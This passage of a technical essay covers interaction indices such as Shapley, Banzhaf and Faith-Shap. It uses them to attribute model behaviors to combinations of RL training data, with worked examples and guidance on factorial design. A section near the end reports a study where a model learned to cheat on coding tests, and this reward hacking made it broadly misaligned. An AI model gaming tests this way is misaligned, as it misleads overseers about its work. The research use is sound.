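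The Shapley interaction index treats i and j as one item, so the behavior depends on t − 1 items. The second difference is 1 when the merged item comes after the other t − 2, which has probability 1/(t − 1). The Shapley-Taylor index keeps i and j separate, and the second difference is 1 when they are the last two of the t components to appear. All t(t − 1)/2 pairs are equally likely to be last, so the probability is 2/(t(t − 1)).

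Irrelevant components do not affect either result, since only the relative order of the t components matters. For a general v, the index of i and j is a weighted sum of a(R) over all groups R that contain both. The weight is 1/(r − 1) for Shapley interaction and 2/(r(r − 1)) for Shapley-Taylor, where r is the size of R. For components 1 and 3 in the two-skill example, the Shapley interaction index is 1 − ½ − ½ + ⅓ = ⅓, as before.

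The number of subsets doubles with each added component, so computing these indices exactly soon requires too many runs. Averaging over a sample of random orders approximates the indices.

### Banzhaf and Faith-Shap

The Banzhaf interaction index gives every context the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻². This is equivalent to including each of the other components independently with probability ½, so the index equals D̄(½). The effects in a full factorial experiment are Banzhaf indices, up to a scaling factor.

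This index satisfies the recursive axiom but not efficiency, even for single components. In the two-skill example, each of the four components has a Banzhaf value of ⅜, so the values add up to 1½ instead of 1. However, the index satisfies 2-efficiency, which makes it less sensitive to how a developer divides the training data into components. If two components are merged, the merged component's value is the sum of their separate values, and the same holds for interactions with a third component. For example, if components 3 and 4 were merged, their Banzhaf interaction with component 1 would be ½, the sum of their separate interactions of ¼ each. The Shapley interaction index for the merged component would also be ½, but the separate scores add up to ⅔.

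*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) instead approximates v(S) by a constant plus a score for each component and each pair in S. It chooses the scores that minimize the weighted squared error over all subsets, and requires an exact fit for the empty set and the full set. A set of s components has weight proportional to 1 / [C(n, s) s(n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size, so each very small or very large set counts much more than one of medium size. The resulting pair score is again an average of second differences, in which a context of size t has weight 6(t + 1)!(n − t − 1)! / (n + 1)!.

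Faith-Shap satisfies the efficiency, linearity, symmetry and dummy axioms, and Tsai and colleagues prove that no other index fitted in this way satisfies all four. It does not satisfy the recursive or interaction distribution axioms, so a single component can receive positive or negative credit for a behavior that needs several. If the fit instead weights every subset equally, the pair scores are the Banzhaf interaction indices.

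The table shows each pair's score for a behavior that needs t components.

| Components needed (t) | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Banzhaf | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.055 |

All four scores shrink as the behavior needs more components, even though the full mix still produces the behavior completely. Shapley interaction scores shrink most slowly. At t = 10, noise between runs could easily hide a Shapley-Taylor score of 0.022 or a Banzhaf score of 0.004.

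### Which contexts each index favors

Two other indices put more weight on large contexts. Marichal and Roubens's *The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games* introduced one that mirrors Shapley-Taylor. For a pair i and j, the context contains every other component that comes before the later of the two, so it tends to be large. Fujimoto and colleagues also describe an external index, which puts all its weight on the context that contains every other component.

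With 20 components, each pair has 18 others that may be present or absent. The table shows how each index divides its weight among very small, medium and very large contexts.

| Index | 0 to 2 others present | 7 to 11 others present | 16 to 18 others present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 28.4% | 26.3% | 3.2% |
| Shapley interaction | 15.8% | 26.3% | 15.8% |
| Faith-Shap | 8.0% | 36.8% | 8.0% |
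| Banzhaf | 0.07% | 76.2% | 0.07% |
| Chaining | 3.2% | 26.3% | 28.4% |
| External | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Most developers train on nearly everything they have and want to know what would happen if they removed one or two components. Shapley-Taylor suits them poorly because its single scores come entirely from models trained on one component, and its pair scores depend heavily on models trained on only a few. NVIDIA found that RL on single environments caused regressions that joint training did not, which suggests that such models can behave very differently from the one the developer will release.

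An example from Tsai and colleagues shows how much this can matter. The outcome depends on 11 components. It is 0 when fewer than two are present, and otherwise equals the number present minus 0.1 for each pair present. The second difference for any pair is 1.9 in the empty context, −1.1 with one other component, and −0.1 with two or more others, where the pair overlaps slightly. The Shapley-Taylor index is +0.1 for every pair, which would suggest that the components reinforce each other. The Shapley interaction index is 0, Faith-Shap gives −0.091, and Banzhaf gives about −0.11. The chaining index gives −0.1, which matches what the developer would observe in the full mix.

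The drop in the behavior from removing both i and j is exactly the sum of their leave-one-out effects minus their external index. In the two-skill example, components 1 and 2 each have a leave-one-out effect of zero and the pair has an external index of −1, so removing both eliminates the behavior. In a group of t components that are all needed, every pair has an external index of 1, however large t is.

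But the external index misses redundancy among three or more components. If any one of three environments is enough to teach a behavior, the third still teaches it after the other two are removed, so the external index is 0 for every pair. The Shapley interaction index is −½ for every pair because it also includes the context without the third environment.

As a compromise, a developer can choose how many components to leave out on average. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that every index in a broad class, which includes all six in the table when applied to pairs, averages D̄(x) over some distribution of x. The developer can put all the weight on x = 0.9, so that each other component is present with probability 0.9. With 20 components, 73% of the weight falls on contexts that lack at most two of the others. If a behavior needs five components, each pair of them scores 0.73, compared with 0.13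 under the ordinary Banzhaf index. The developer could still detect the threefold redundancy in principle, but the score would be only −0.1, because the third environment is absent from a tenth of the contexts.

### Two hard cases

Dhamdhere and colleagues use two examples to argue against the Shapley interaction index. In one, each of three components adds 1 to the outcome, and all three together add a further c. The second difference of any pair is 0 when the third component is absent and c when it is present. The Shapley interaction index weights these two contexts equally, so it gives each pair c/2. Shapley-Taylor weights them ⅔ and ⅓ respectively, so it gives each pair c/3.

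In the other, a behavior appears when at least two of three components are present. This could happen if each environment adds the same amount to a hidden tendency and two are enough to cross a threshold. Without the third component, the second difference of a pair is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. With it, the second difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because either member of the pair already produces the behavior together with the third. For every pair, the Shapley interaction index is ½ − ½ = 0 and the Shapley-Taylor index is ⅔ − ⅓ = ⅓.

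The Möbius coefficients give the same scores. Each pair has a coefficient of 1 and the triple has −2, so each pair's Shapley interaction index is 1 − 2/2 = 0 and its Shapley-Taylor index is 1 − 2/3 = ⅓.

The zero also occurs with more than three components. Suppose a behavior appears when at least m of n components are present, with m between 2 and n − 1. A pair's second difference is +1 in contexts of size m − 2, −1 in contexts of size m − 1, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley interaction index weights all sizes equally, so the +1 and −1 terms cancel and every pair scores 0. Shapley-Taylor puts slightly more weight on the smaller size, so each pair scores 1 divided by the number of pairs, whatever the value of m.

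### Sharing credit or finding pairs

Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute the problem in both examples to the lack of efficiency. With the three-way term, the Shapley interaction scores add up to 3c/2, although the term contributes only c. For a behavior that needs n components, the scores add up to n/2 instead of 1, so no fixed correction would work for behaviors that need different numbers of components.

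Dhamdhere and colleagues also object that the inflated pair scores distort the main effects. The index does not define separate main effects, but a natural way to get them is to subtract half the sum of a component's pair scores from its Shapley value. For the example with the three-way term, they report the result as 1 − c/3, which appears to be a slip. The Shapley value is 1 + c/3 and half the sum of the pair scores is c/2, so the main effect is 1 − c/6. Their objection still holds, because the main effect becomes negative when c exceeds 6 (not 3), even though every component in this example raises the outcome in every context.

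Their most striking case is the any-two-of-three behavior, which depends entirely on combinations even though every pair scores zero. The Shapley interaction index of the whole triple is −2, which they call non-intuitive. For larger majority functions, where the outcome is 1 if at least half the components are present, the sum of the scores over all groups grows without limit and alternates in sign.

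These objections matter most when the scores are meant to divide up a total, because efficiency is a rule for sharing credit. Gevaert and Saeys say that values that do not add up to the total can be a problem "in specific contexts", such as distributing what a group has produced. A developer looking for a harmful pair has no fixed amount to distribute. For this purpose, c/2 is a correct average of 0 and c, and the scores add up to more than c only because all three pairs depend on the same three-way term. Efficiency is even a disadvantage here, because the pairs in a large group must share a fixed amount, which makes each score smaller and harder to distinguish from noise.

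The zeros for the any-two-of-three behavior are a more serious problem for detection, and efficiency does not solve it. Faith-Shap satisfies efficiency but also gives every pair a score of 0. Shapley-Taylor avoids these zeros because it puts more weight on small contexts, but its scores can cancel for other behaviors. For example, if a behavior appears only with exactly two of the three components, each pair's second difference is +1 without the third component and −2 with it, and these cancel under Shapley-Taylor's weights.

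| Index | Three-way term c | Any two of three | Exactly two of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | c/2 | 0 | −½ |
| Shapley-Taylor | c/3 | ⅓ | 0 |
| Banzhaf | c/2 | 0 | −½ |
| Faith-Shap | c/2 | 0 | −½ |
| Chaining | 2c/3 | −⅓ | −1 |
| External | c | −1 | −2 |

In the last column, the Shapley-Taylor index is zero because of efficiency. The behavior is absent both from the model trained on the full mix and from the model trained on nothing, so the scores must sum to zero. No component produces the behavior alone, so the single scores are zero. The three pairs have equal scores, so each of those must also be zero. A developer relying on these scores would not see that removing any one component makes the behavior appear.

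Researchers have not agreed on one way to extend the Shapley value to groups. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) calls this an open question and describes n-Shapley values, which combine Shapley interaction scores so that they add up to the total, as efficiency requires. Positive and negative second differences can still cancel in a pair's score.

Fujimoto and colleagues caution that an index of zero means only that the members of a group have no joint interaction on average, so they may still interact in some contexts. To detect interactions that cancel out, a developer can report a pair's average second difference separately for each context size. For the any-two-of-three behavior, this gives +1 without the third component and −1 with it, instead of a single average of 0. The triple's score of −2 is the change in a pair's second difference when the third component is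 added. The breakdown also shows where to apply the stricter test for joint causation, which needs a specific context. Every pair passes that test when no other components are present, even though its Shapley interaction index is zero.

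## The indices worked out on three reinforcement learning domains

Computing an interaction index exactly requires a result for every subset of the components, and published RL studies rarely include them all. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) report all the subsets for three components. They trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on math, puzzle and code data, separately and in every combination. The math data consists of 10,000 DeepScaleR problems and 10,000 CountDown tasks, in which the model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. The puzzle data contains about 7,800 logic puzzles, and the code data contains 12,000 programming problems.

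The outcome here is the model's average score on HumanEval and MBPP, two tests of short Python tasks. Higher scores are better, so a negative interaction means two components together hurt coding more than their separate effects predict.

| Training data | HumanEval | MBPP | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 70.12 | 64.80 | 67.46 |
| Math | 66.46 | 62.00 | 64.23 |
| Puzzle | 78.70 | 64.00 | 71.35 |
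| Code | 80.49 | 67.40 | 73.95 |
| Math and puzzle | 25.00 | 64.80 | 44.90 |
| Puzzle and code | 84.15 | 65.60 | 74.88 |
| Math and code | 82.32 | 67.80 | 75.06 |
| All three | 78.66 | 68.60 | 73.63 |

Seven of the eight code scores lie between 64 and 76. The model trained on math and puzzles scores 44.90.

### Math and puzzle data together

Math data alone lowers the code score by 3.23 points and puzzle data alone raises it by 3.89. If these effects added up, training on both would give 68.12. The second difference without code data is therefore

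44.90 − 64.23 − 71.35 + 67.46 = −23.22

With code data in all four runs, it nearly disappears:

73.63 − 75.06 − 74.88 + 73.95 = −2.36

Averaging the two values, −23.22 and −2.36, gives a Shapley interaction index of −12.79, and weighting them ⅔ and ⅓ gives a Shapley-Taylor index of −16.27. With three components, the Banzhaf index and Faith-Shap equal the Shapley interaction index. The chaining index is −9.31, and the external index is −2.36. All six indices are negative, but the largest in magnitude is about seven times the smallest.

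Adding puzzle data to the base model raises the code score, but adding it to math data lowers the score by 19.33 points. If we take these scores at face value, the interaction does not depend on the scale either.

### The other pairs and the triple

| Pair | Second difference without the third component | With the third component | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math and puzzle | −23.22 | −2.36 | −12.79 | −16.27 |
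| Math and code | +4.34 | +25.20 | +14.77 | +11.29 |
| Puzzle and code | −2.96 | +17.90 | +7.47 | +3.99 |

Adding the third component raises the second difference by 20.86 in every row. This increase is the Möbius coefficient of the triple, and it reflects how code data masks the harm from the other two components.

The Shapley-Taylor scores satisfy efficiency. The single scores (−3.23, +3.89 and +6.49) sum to 7.15, and the pair scores sum to −0.98 before rounding. The total is 6.17, which equals 73.63 − 67.46.

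The Shapley interaction index is largest for math and code, although training a model on just those two has no remarkable effect. Most of the +14.77 comes from the context with puzzle data, where code data repairs the damage that math and puzzle data cause together. A developer who ranked pairs by the size of this index would investigate math and code first. Shapley-Taylor ranks math and puzzle first, because it gives more weight to the context without code data, where the harm appears.

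### What fewer runs would have shown

When a developer trains on math, puzzle and code data together and then leaves out one at a time, removing math data raises the code score by 1.25 points, removing puzzle data raises it by 1.43, and removing code data lowers it by 28.73. Training the base model on code data alone raises the score by only 6.49 points, so most of code data's apparent value in the full mix comes from preventing the drop that math and puzzle data cause together without it. A developer who saw only the leave-one-out results would naturally conclude that code data teaches the model to code and the other data hardly matters.

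When trained on math and puzzle data without code, the model scores 22.56 points lower than it did before any training, so something in that data must be harmful. Leave-one-out can't show whether the harm comes from the math data, the puzzle data or the combination. Training on each alone would show that neither does much damage by itself.

Adding one component at a time to the base model also reveals nothing unusual. If the three effects were additive, the full mix would score 74.61. It scores 73.63, a gap of −0.98. This gap is the sum of the three Shapley-Taylor pair scores, and it is small only because a large negative score and two positive ones cancel. A developer who had the base model, the three single-component runs and the full run could easily conclude that the components do not interact.

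### Whether the model lost its ability to code

The collapse occurs entirely on HumanEval. Without code data, the second difference is −50.04 on HumanEval and +3.60 on MBPP. A general loss of coding ability should have lowered both scores. Li and colleagues suggest that code differs too much in structure from math and puzzles for skills to carry over. The HumanEval score rose slightly during training and then fell sharply, which they describe as catastrophic forgetting.

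Answer formatting could better explain the split between the two tests. The HumanEval prompt includes an instruction to reason first and then put the answer inside answer tags, but no examples. The MBPP prompt includes three solved tasks and doesn't mention the tags. A model that has learned from math and puzzles to put a short final answer in the tags might fail HumanEval even if it can write the code.

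Another experiment in the same study shows how much formatting can affect scores. After training on one set of puzzles, the base model scored 51.80 on MBPP with the prompt template used in training, 64.40 with a second template and 3.00 with a third. However, its HumanEval score stayed between 60 and 64 with all three, so this is only indirect evidence about the HumanEval collapse.

The stricter test for joint causation can be applied to failures on HumanEval, where the failure rate is 33.54% after math training, 21.30% after puzzle training and 75.00% after both. The excess is 75.00 − 33.54 − 21.30 = 20.16, so if these rates are reliable, at least a fifth of cases fail after training on both but would not fail after training on either alone. For the average of the two benchmarks, the excess is negative, so the test is inconclusive. If the failures were in formatting, they would still be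 a joint effect of math and puzzle data, but they would be much easier to repair than a lost skill.

### Two datasets inside one component

The math component may also be too coarse. Training on CountDown alone lowered the HumanEval score to 23.78, about as low as training on all the math and puzzle data did. Training on DeepScaleR alone raised it to 82.00, and training on both math datasets gave 66.46, so DeepScaleR appears to mask most of the drop that CountDown causes.

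Puzzle data might then do no damage itself and only weaken DeepScaleR's protection. In that case, math and puzzle data would still interact as whole components, but the developer should remove or repair CountDown rather than separate math from puzzles. The results fit this explanation imperfectly, because CountDown alone also lowered MBPP to 35.40, and training on all the math and puzzle data left it at the base model's 64.80.

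### Different settings and single runs

Li and colleagues used different training settings whenever a run included math data:

| Setting | Runs with math data | Puzzle data alone | Code data alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum answer length (tokens) | 8,192 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Attempts per problem | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Problems per batch | 256 | 128 | 128 |
| Passes through the data | 12 | 25 | 15 |

The second difference of math and puzzle compares the effect of puzzle data under the math settings (−19.33) with its effect under the puzzle settings (+3.89). Some of the gap could come from the settings, because they may change what puzzle data does. If the math settings only shifted every score by the same amount, the shift would cancel out, because it would affect both the run with math alone and the run with math and puzzles.

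The study also reports one score per combination, with no repeated runs. Noise of one or two points per run could explain the second difference of −2.36, but not the one of −23.22. A single run that went badly wrong could explain −23.22, since that figure depends heavily on one unusual score. The Möbius coefficient of +20.86 depends on the same score, so it is not independent evidence.

### Replications that would settle it

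The easiest check, which requires no training, is to use the saved models to read the failed HumanEval answers, extract any code regardless of tags, and run the tests again. Someone with the models could also add solved examples to the HumanEval prompt. If the score returned to around 70, the collapse would be a formatting problem.

If it did not, the next step would be to repeat the math, puzzle, and combined math-and-puzzle trainings with several seeds each. All should use the same settings, which mainly means training on puzzles with the math settings. The base model needs no retraining. If the second difference stayed near −23 on average, this would confirm that math and puzzle training interact when there is no code data.

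A developer could then train separately on CountDown with puzzles and on DeepScaleR with puzzles to see which part of the math data matters. If only the first combination collapsed, CountDown would be the likely source. The developer would also have to repeat the four runs that include code data to confirm that code data prevents the collapse.

### Interference in later studies

Two studies from 2026 found much smaller losses. *To Mix or To Merge* fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples and then used RL on math, coding, science, instruction following and tool use, both separately and jointly. The joint model beat the specialist for the relevant domain on six of nine benchmarks, and its largest loss was 2.29 points, on a coding benchmark. Ding, Xiong and Yang, in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on four domains. Compared with the specialists, their joint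 model lost 4.06 points on code, 2.04 on math and 1.20 on question answering, and gained 0.73 on creative writing. They used single training runs and advise caution about small differences.

These results don't contradict the collapse, which appears only in a model trained without code data. The joint models had training data for every domain tested. By the same comparison, Li and colleagues' full mix loses only 0.32 points on code relative to the code specialist, gains 2.27 on math and loses 12.25 on puzzles.

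Neither of the later studies trained jointly on pairs of domains. *To Mix or To Merge* reports results for pairs, but the researchers made those models by combining the weights of two finished specialists, which is not the same as training on both datasets. Ding and colleagues come closer with two models that trained on one domain after another and never on code:

| Training, in order | Code score | Second difference |
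|---|---|---|
| None | 29.57 | |
| Question answering, then math | 32.53 | −4.62 |
| Math, then creative writing | 32.82 | −0.41 |

Both second differences are negative, but both models still code slightly better than the starting model. This is some evidence that leaving out code data does not usually cause a collapse.

The interaction can also be large when the joint model loses little relative to the specialists. On one version of LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, all five specialists in *To Mix or To Merge* beat the fine-tuned starting model, and their gains total 26.40 points. The joint model gained only 7.29. The efficiency property therefore requires the ten Shapley-Taylor pair scores to sum to 7.29 − 26.40 = −19.11. Much of this shortfall is probably due to redundancy, because several domains improve the same general reasoning skills. Part of it may come from shorter training, since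 the joint model trained for 1,000 steps across all five domains, while each specialist trained for 400 on one. In either case, a negative score does not necessarily mean that a pair is harmful.

The starting model may explain much of the difference between the studies. *To Mix or To Merge* fine-tuned its model first because the base model could barely produce well-formed code, which RL needs to give useful rewards. Li and colleagues also trained the instruct version of their model, which had already been fine-tuned. Training on CountDown lowered the instruct version's HumanEval score by only 3.05 points, compared with 46.34 for the base model. They did not train the instruct version on math and puzzles together, and the replications would benefit from including that run.

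Larger losses still occur in newer models. In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B jointly on math, code, instruction following and chat. The model's code score fell from 33.10 to 26.03, even though a quarter of the data was code. They don't report results for a version trained only on code, so the other domains or the code training itself could have caused the drop. Three methods designed to reduce conflict between domains reached code scores of 38 to 45 on the same mix, so the loss depends on the training algorithm as well as the data.

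It can depend even more on the order of training. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on math, science and logic problems. It scored 95.37 on logic when they mixed the three domains, but 63.80 when they trained on science, then math, then logic. A model trained on logic alone scored 88.14. Adding math and science therefore raised the logic score by about 7 points when the domains were mixed and lowered it by about 24 when they were trained in that sequence.

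## Factorial designs for training runs

Li and colleagues tested all eight combinations of math, puzzle and code data. This is a full factorial design, an experiment that covers every combination of the components. It requires 2ⁿ runs for n components, although the run with no components uses the starting model and needs no training.

Every run contributes to the estimate of every effect. The main effect of math data is the average of the four scores with math minus the average of the four without it, and regrouping the same eight scores gives the main effects of puzzle and code data. A developer who instead compared the base model with three models trained on one component each would need 16 runs, four of each model, to estimate each effect from four runs against four. Those runs could not be used to estimate interactions.

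### Half the Banzhaf index

A component's sign is +1 in runs that include it and −1 in runs that don't. The product of the signs for components i and j is +1 in runs with both or neither and −1 in runs with exactly one. Their two-way effect is the average of the outcome v where the product is +1, minus the average where it is −1. *Causal inference from 2ᵏ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin, 2012) expresses this effect as the signed sum of all the outcomes divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹.

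Now group the runs by context. Each context T contributes its second difference, D(T). Since there are 2ⁿ⁻² contexts,

two-way effect = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ D(T) = ½ · (1/2ⁿ⁻²) Σ D(T)

The expression after the ½ is the Banzhaf interaction index, the second difference averaged equally over all contexts. For math and puzzle data, the two-way effect is (−23.22 − 2.36)/4 = −6.40, half the index of −12.79.

Regression software usually reports the coefficient of the product of signs, which is the pair's Fourier coefficient and equals a quarter of the index. An average second difference of 20 points therefore appears as 10 in a table of factorial effects and as 5 in regression output. A single component's main effect equals its Banzhaf value, with no factor of ½.

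### How precise the estimate is

Suppose N runs cover all the combinations equally often, and results from repeated runs on the same set have a standard deviation of s. The estimated average second difference is

(mean with both) − (mean with only i) − (mean with only j) + (mean with neither)

Each mean covers N/4 runs, so its variance is 4s²/N. The four means come from separate runs, so their variances add up to 16s²/N, and the standard error of the second difference is 4s/√N. A main effect compares two means of N/2 runs each, so its standard error is 2s/√N. Estimating a second difference as precisely as a main effect therefore takes four times as many runs.

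The table applies this to an average second difference of 20 percentage points, assuming s is 5 points and the developer knows s. The last column is the chance that the estimate differs significantly from zero at the 5% level.

| Runs | Standard error | Effect in standard errors | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 52% |
| 8 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 81% |
| 16 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 98% |
| 64 | 2.5 | 8.0 | over 99.9% |

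Smaller effects are much harder to measure. According to *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and Incorrect Inference in Randomized Experiments*, most experiments are too small to detect interactions, and significant interaction estimates tend to exaggerate the true effect. With 16 runs and s = 5, an estimate must be at least 9.8 points from zero to be significant. If the true second difference is 5 points, any significant estimate with the right sign is at least 1.96 times the true value.

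### Five components in 16 runs

A full factorial with five components takes 32 runs, and the number doubles with each additional component. *Process Improvement*, a chapter of the statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends switching at five factors to a fractional design, which runs only a carefully chosen subset of the combinations.

Such a design for components A to E uses all 16 combinations of A, B, C and D, and includes E whenever the product of their four signs is +1, so E = ABCD. Any sign multiplied by itself is +1, so multiplying both sides by E gives the defining relation I = ABCDE, where I is a column of +1s. This rule selects every set with an odd number of components, and the opposite rule, E = −ABCD, selects every set with an even number.

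| Defining relation | Sets in the design | Two-way effect reported for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| I = ABCDE | 5 single components, 10 triples, the full mix | AB + CDE |
| I = −ABCDE | the starting model, 10 pairs, 5 leave-one-out sets | AB − CDE |

The last column follows from the defining relation. Multiplying I = ABCDE by AB gives AB = CDE, so the pair A and B has the same sign column as the triple C, D and E. No analysis of these 16 runs can separate the two effects, and the reported value is their sum. Statisticians call this aliasing or confounding. SAS's *The FACTEX Procedure* lists the same pattern for five factors in a production process, where the catalyst-temperature pair shares its estimate with the triple of feed rate, agitation rate and concentration.

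Suppose a behavior appears exactly when C, D and E are all present. In the odd-sized design, it appears in two runs, CDE and the full mix. The four runs with both A and B include the full mix, and the four with neither include CDE, so the behavior's average is ¼ in each group. It never appears in the runs with only one of A and B. The estimated second difference of A and B is therefore ½, the same as for C and D, even though A and B have no effect on the behavior.

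In the even-sized design, the estimate for A and B is −½. Running both halves restores the full factorial and gives the correct value of 0. With little noise, a developer could also see from the individual runs that the behavior doesn't require A or B, because it appears in the CDE run.

NIST calls the two halves of a three-factor design equally good, but for training runs they differ. With five components, the half with even-sized sets requires only 15 trainings, because the empty set is the starting model, which already exists. This half also includes every leave-one-out set. The half with odd-sized sets includes the full mix, which the developer has probably trained anyway.

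The 16 runs in each half are just enough to estimate the overall mean, the five main effects and the ten pairwise interactions. No information is left for estimating s, so the developer must estimate it from repeated runs.

### Resolution

The resolution of a design is the length of the shortest term in its defining relation, so the five-component design has resolution V. The resolution determines which effects the design can separate:

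- Resolution III: main effects share estimates with pairs.
- Resolution IV: main effects are free of pairs, but pairs share estimates with other pairs.
- Resolution V: main effects and pairs are free of each other, but pairs share estimates with triples.

*Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025), a lecture, gives an example of a resolution IV design with four factors in eight runs. The AB interaction shares an estimate with CD, AC with BD, and AD with BC. A developer who found a large value for the AB and CD estimate would not know which pair was responsible. If the AB interaction raised a behavior and the CD interaction lowered it by the same amount, the estimate would be zero.

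Resolution III can mislead even about single components. NIST gives eight results for a three-factor experiment and calculates the main effects from all eight runs or from half of them. Completing the calculation for both halves gives:

| Factor | All eight runs | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 8.5 | 8 | 9 |
| X2 | 1.5 | 16 | −13 |
| X3 | 6.5 | 10 | 3 |

The two halves give similar estimates only for X1, although NIST describes the estimates as similar. The first half makes X2 look like the most important factor, and the second half gives it a large effect in the opposite direction. X2's actual main effect is only 1.5. The rest of each estimate comes from the interaction between X1 and X3, which has an effect of −14.5.

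### What Plackett-Burman designs hide

Plackett-Burman designs, published in 1946, estimate many main effects from very few runs. The best-known one handles up to 11 components in 12 runs. It has resolution III, and according to Stat-Ease, a maker of statistics software, each main effect is partially aliased with all 45 pairs of the other ten components.

The estimate includes plus or minus a third of the two-way effect for each of these pairs. For example, two components may cancel, so that the behavior appears with either one alone but not with both or neither. Their main effects are zero, and the design estimates them correctly, so these estimates give no sign that the two components are responsible. Their two-way effect is −1, so each of the nine other components appears to raise or lower the behavior by a third, even though none of them affects it.

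NIST recommends these designs only when interactions are negligible compared with the few important main effects. Sanchez and Sanchez (2005), in *Very Large Fractional Factorial and Central Composite Designs*, warn more generally that screening on main effects can discard factors that matter only through interactions. Aliasing can also let a component with no effect of its own pass the screen.

### Runs needed to separate all pairs

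A developer who wants a separate estimate for every pair needs a resolution V design. The run counts for 8 and 11 components come from NIST, and those for 17 and 21 come from Sanchez and Sanchez. The last column again assumes s = 5.

| Components | Pairs | Full factorial | Resolution V | Standard error of a second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 256 | 64 | 2.5 |
| 11 | 55 | 2,048 | 128 | 1.8 |
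| 17 | 136 | 131,072 | 256 | 1.3 |
| 21 | 210 | 2,097,152 | 512 | 0.9 |

For eight components, NIST also mentions a design with 48 runs. With 21 environments, the number NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Super, a developer would need 512 complete training runs. That is far fewer than the full factorial requires, but still out of reach for most developers. These numbers are large mainly because the design needs enough runs to tell the pairs apart. Noise is a smaller factor, since with s = 5, 16 runs are precise enough to detect a 20-point effect.

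A developer can also vary only the suspected components and keep the others in every run. Varying five of 21 environments takes 16 runs, and every context includes the other 16 environments. The scores therefore describe models trained on close to the full mix, and the ordinary Banzhaf index gives such models almost no weight. The scores don't measure interactions among the 16 fixed environments.

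### The run is the unit of replication

Standard errors depend on how many models a developer trains, and testing the same models on more prompts can't replace additional runs. Suppose the 16 models each answer 1,000 prompts and misbehave on about 20% of them. An analysis that treats the 16,000 answers as independent gives the second difference a standard error of 1.3 points. If the underlying rate also varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the correct standard error is 5.2 points, about four times as large, and even unlimited prompts would only reduce it to 5.

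In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) show how to handle this with few runs. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on coding problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass by cheating. Learning to cheat made the model misaligned more broadly. They tried to prevent this broader misalignment by first training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented such cheating as acceptable, but the resulting models became even more misaligned.

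The error bars in Jose and Stastny's main chart come from pooled evaluation scores, which they note can understate the variation between runs, so they repeated the comparison with one score per run. The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them between 0.25 and 0.36. There are 126 ways to choose which four of the nine runs had the documents, and the actual grouping gives the largest difference, so the p-value is 1/126, or 0.008. They note that this is the smallest p-value they could have obtained with four or five runs per condition, no matter how large the difference was or how many test scenarios they used. When they left out one of their three evaluations, the p-value rose to 0.016.

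This test measures the effect of the documents only on models that learned to cheat, so it does not isolate an interaction. The documents raised misalignment somewhat even before the coding stage, so part of the difference could be an effect they have without the cheating. The interaction is the effect measured here minus the documents' effect on models trained on a repaired version of the coding problems. Jose and Stastny trained those models too, so their runs cover all four conditions.

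Their results also suggest that s can be much larger than 5 points. Models learned to cheat faster and more reliably after training on the documents, and runs that never learned to cheat showed no rise in misalignment. Two runs on the same components can therefore have very different rates of misalignment. If half the runs on each set of components learn to cheat and then misbehave 60% of the time, while the others never misbehave, s is 30 points. A second difference from 16 runs then has a standard error of 30 points, and reducing it to 5 takes 576 runs. Dropping the runs that did not learn to cheat would reduce the variation, but it would also discard part of the components' effect, because they influence whether a model learns to cheat.

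### Seeds and batches

A developer should randomly assign a new seed to each run. If every run uses the same seed, the results may hold only for that seed. Alternatively, the developer can repeat the whole design with several seeds and compare runs that share a seed. This removes any effect the seed has equally on all sets, although two runs on different data may have little in common even with the same seed.

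Other conditions, such as the training software or the model that grades the answers, can change during an experiment that lasts weeks. NIST describes a polishing experiment that runs four settings with low depth by day and four with high depth by night. If the temperature difference between day and night affects the result, depth will appear to matter. Running the settings in random order makes such a coincidence unlikely.

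If the developer knows in advance that conditions will change, blocking is more reliable. In a full factorial with three components, the developer can run the four sets with an odd number of components before a software update and the other four after it. Each component and each pair is then balanced within both batches, so a uniform shift between batches cancels out of their effects. The shift biases only the estimate of the three-way effect. In the 16-run design for five components, main effects and pairs use every column, so splitting the runs into two batches means giving up the estimate of one main effect or pair. The 64-run design for eight components has 27 unused columns, so it can be split without that loss.

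In the study by Li and colleagues, every run with math data used the same special settings, so the batches coincided with the math data component. No analysis can separate the main effect of math data from the effect of those settings.

### Testing many pairs

With 17 components and no real interactions, testing each of the 136 pairs at the 5% level produces about seven false discoveries on average. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. A pair is then significant only if its p-value is below 0.00037, which corresponds to an estimate about 3.6 standard errors from zero.

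Large factorial designs can still detect interactions after this correction. With 256 runs and s = 5, the threshold is 4.5 points. With eight components and 64 runs, it is 7.8 points at the same s, but 47 points if s is 30. Small separate experiments can't do this. If the smallest possible p-value is 0.008, as in *Shallow Beliefs*, no result survives the correction with seven or more comparisons.

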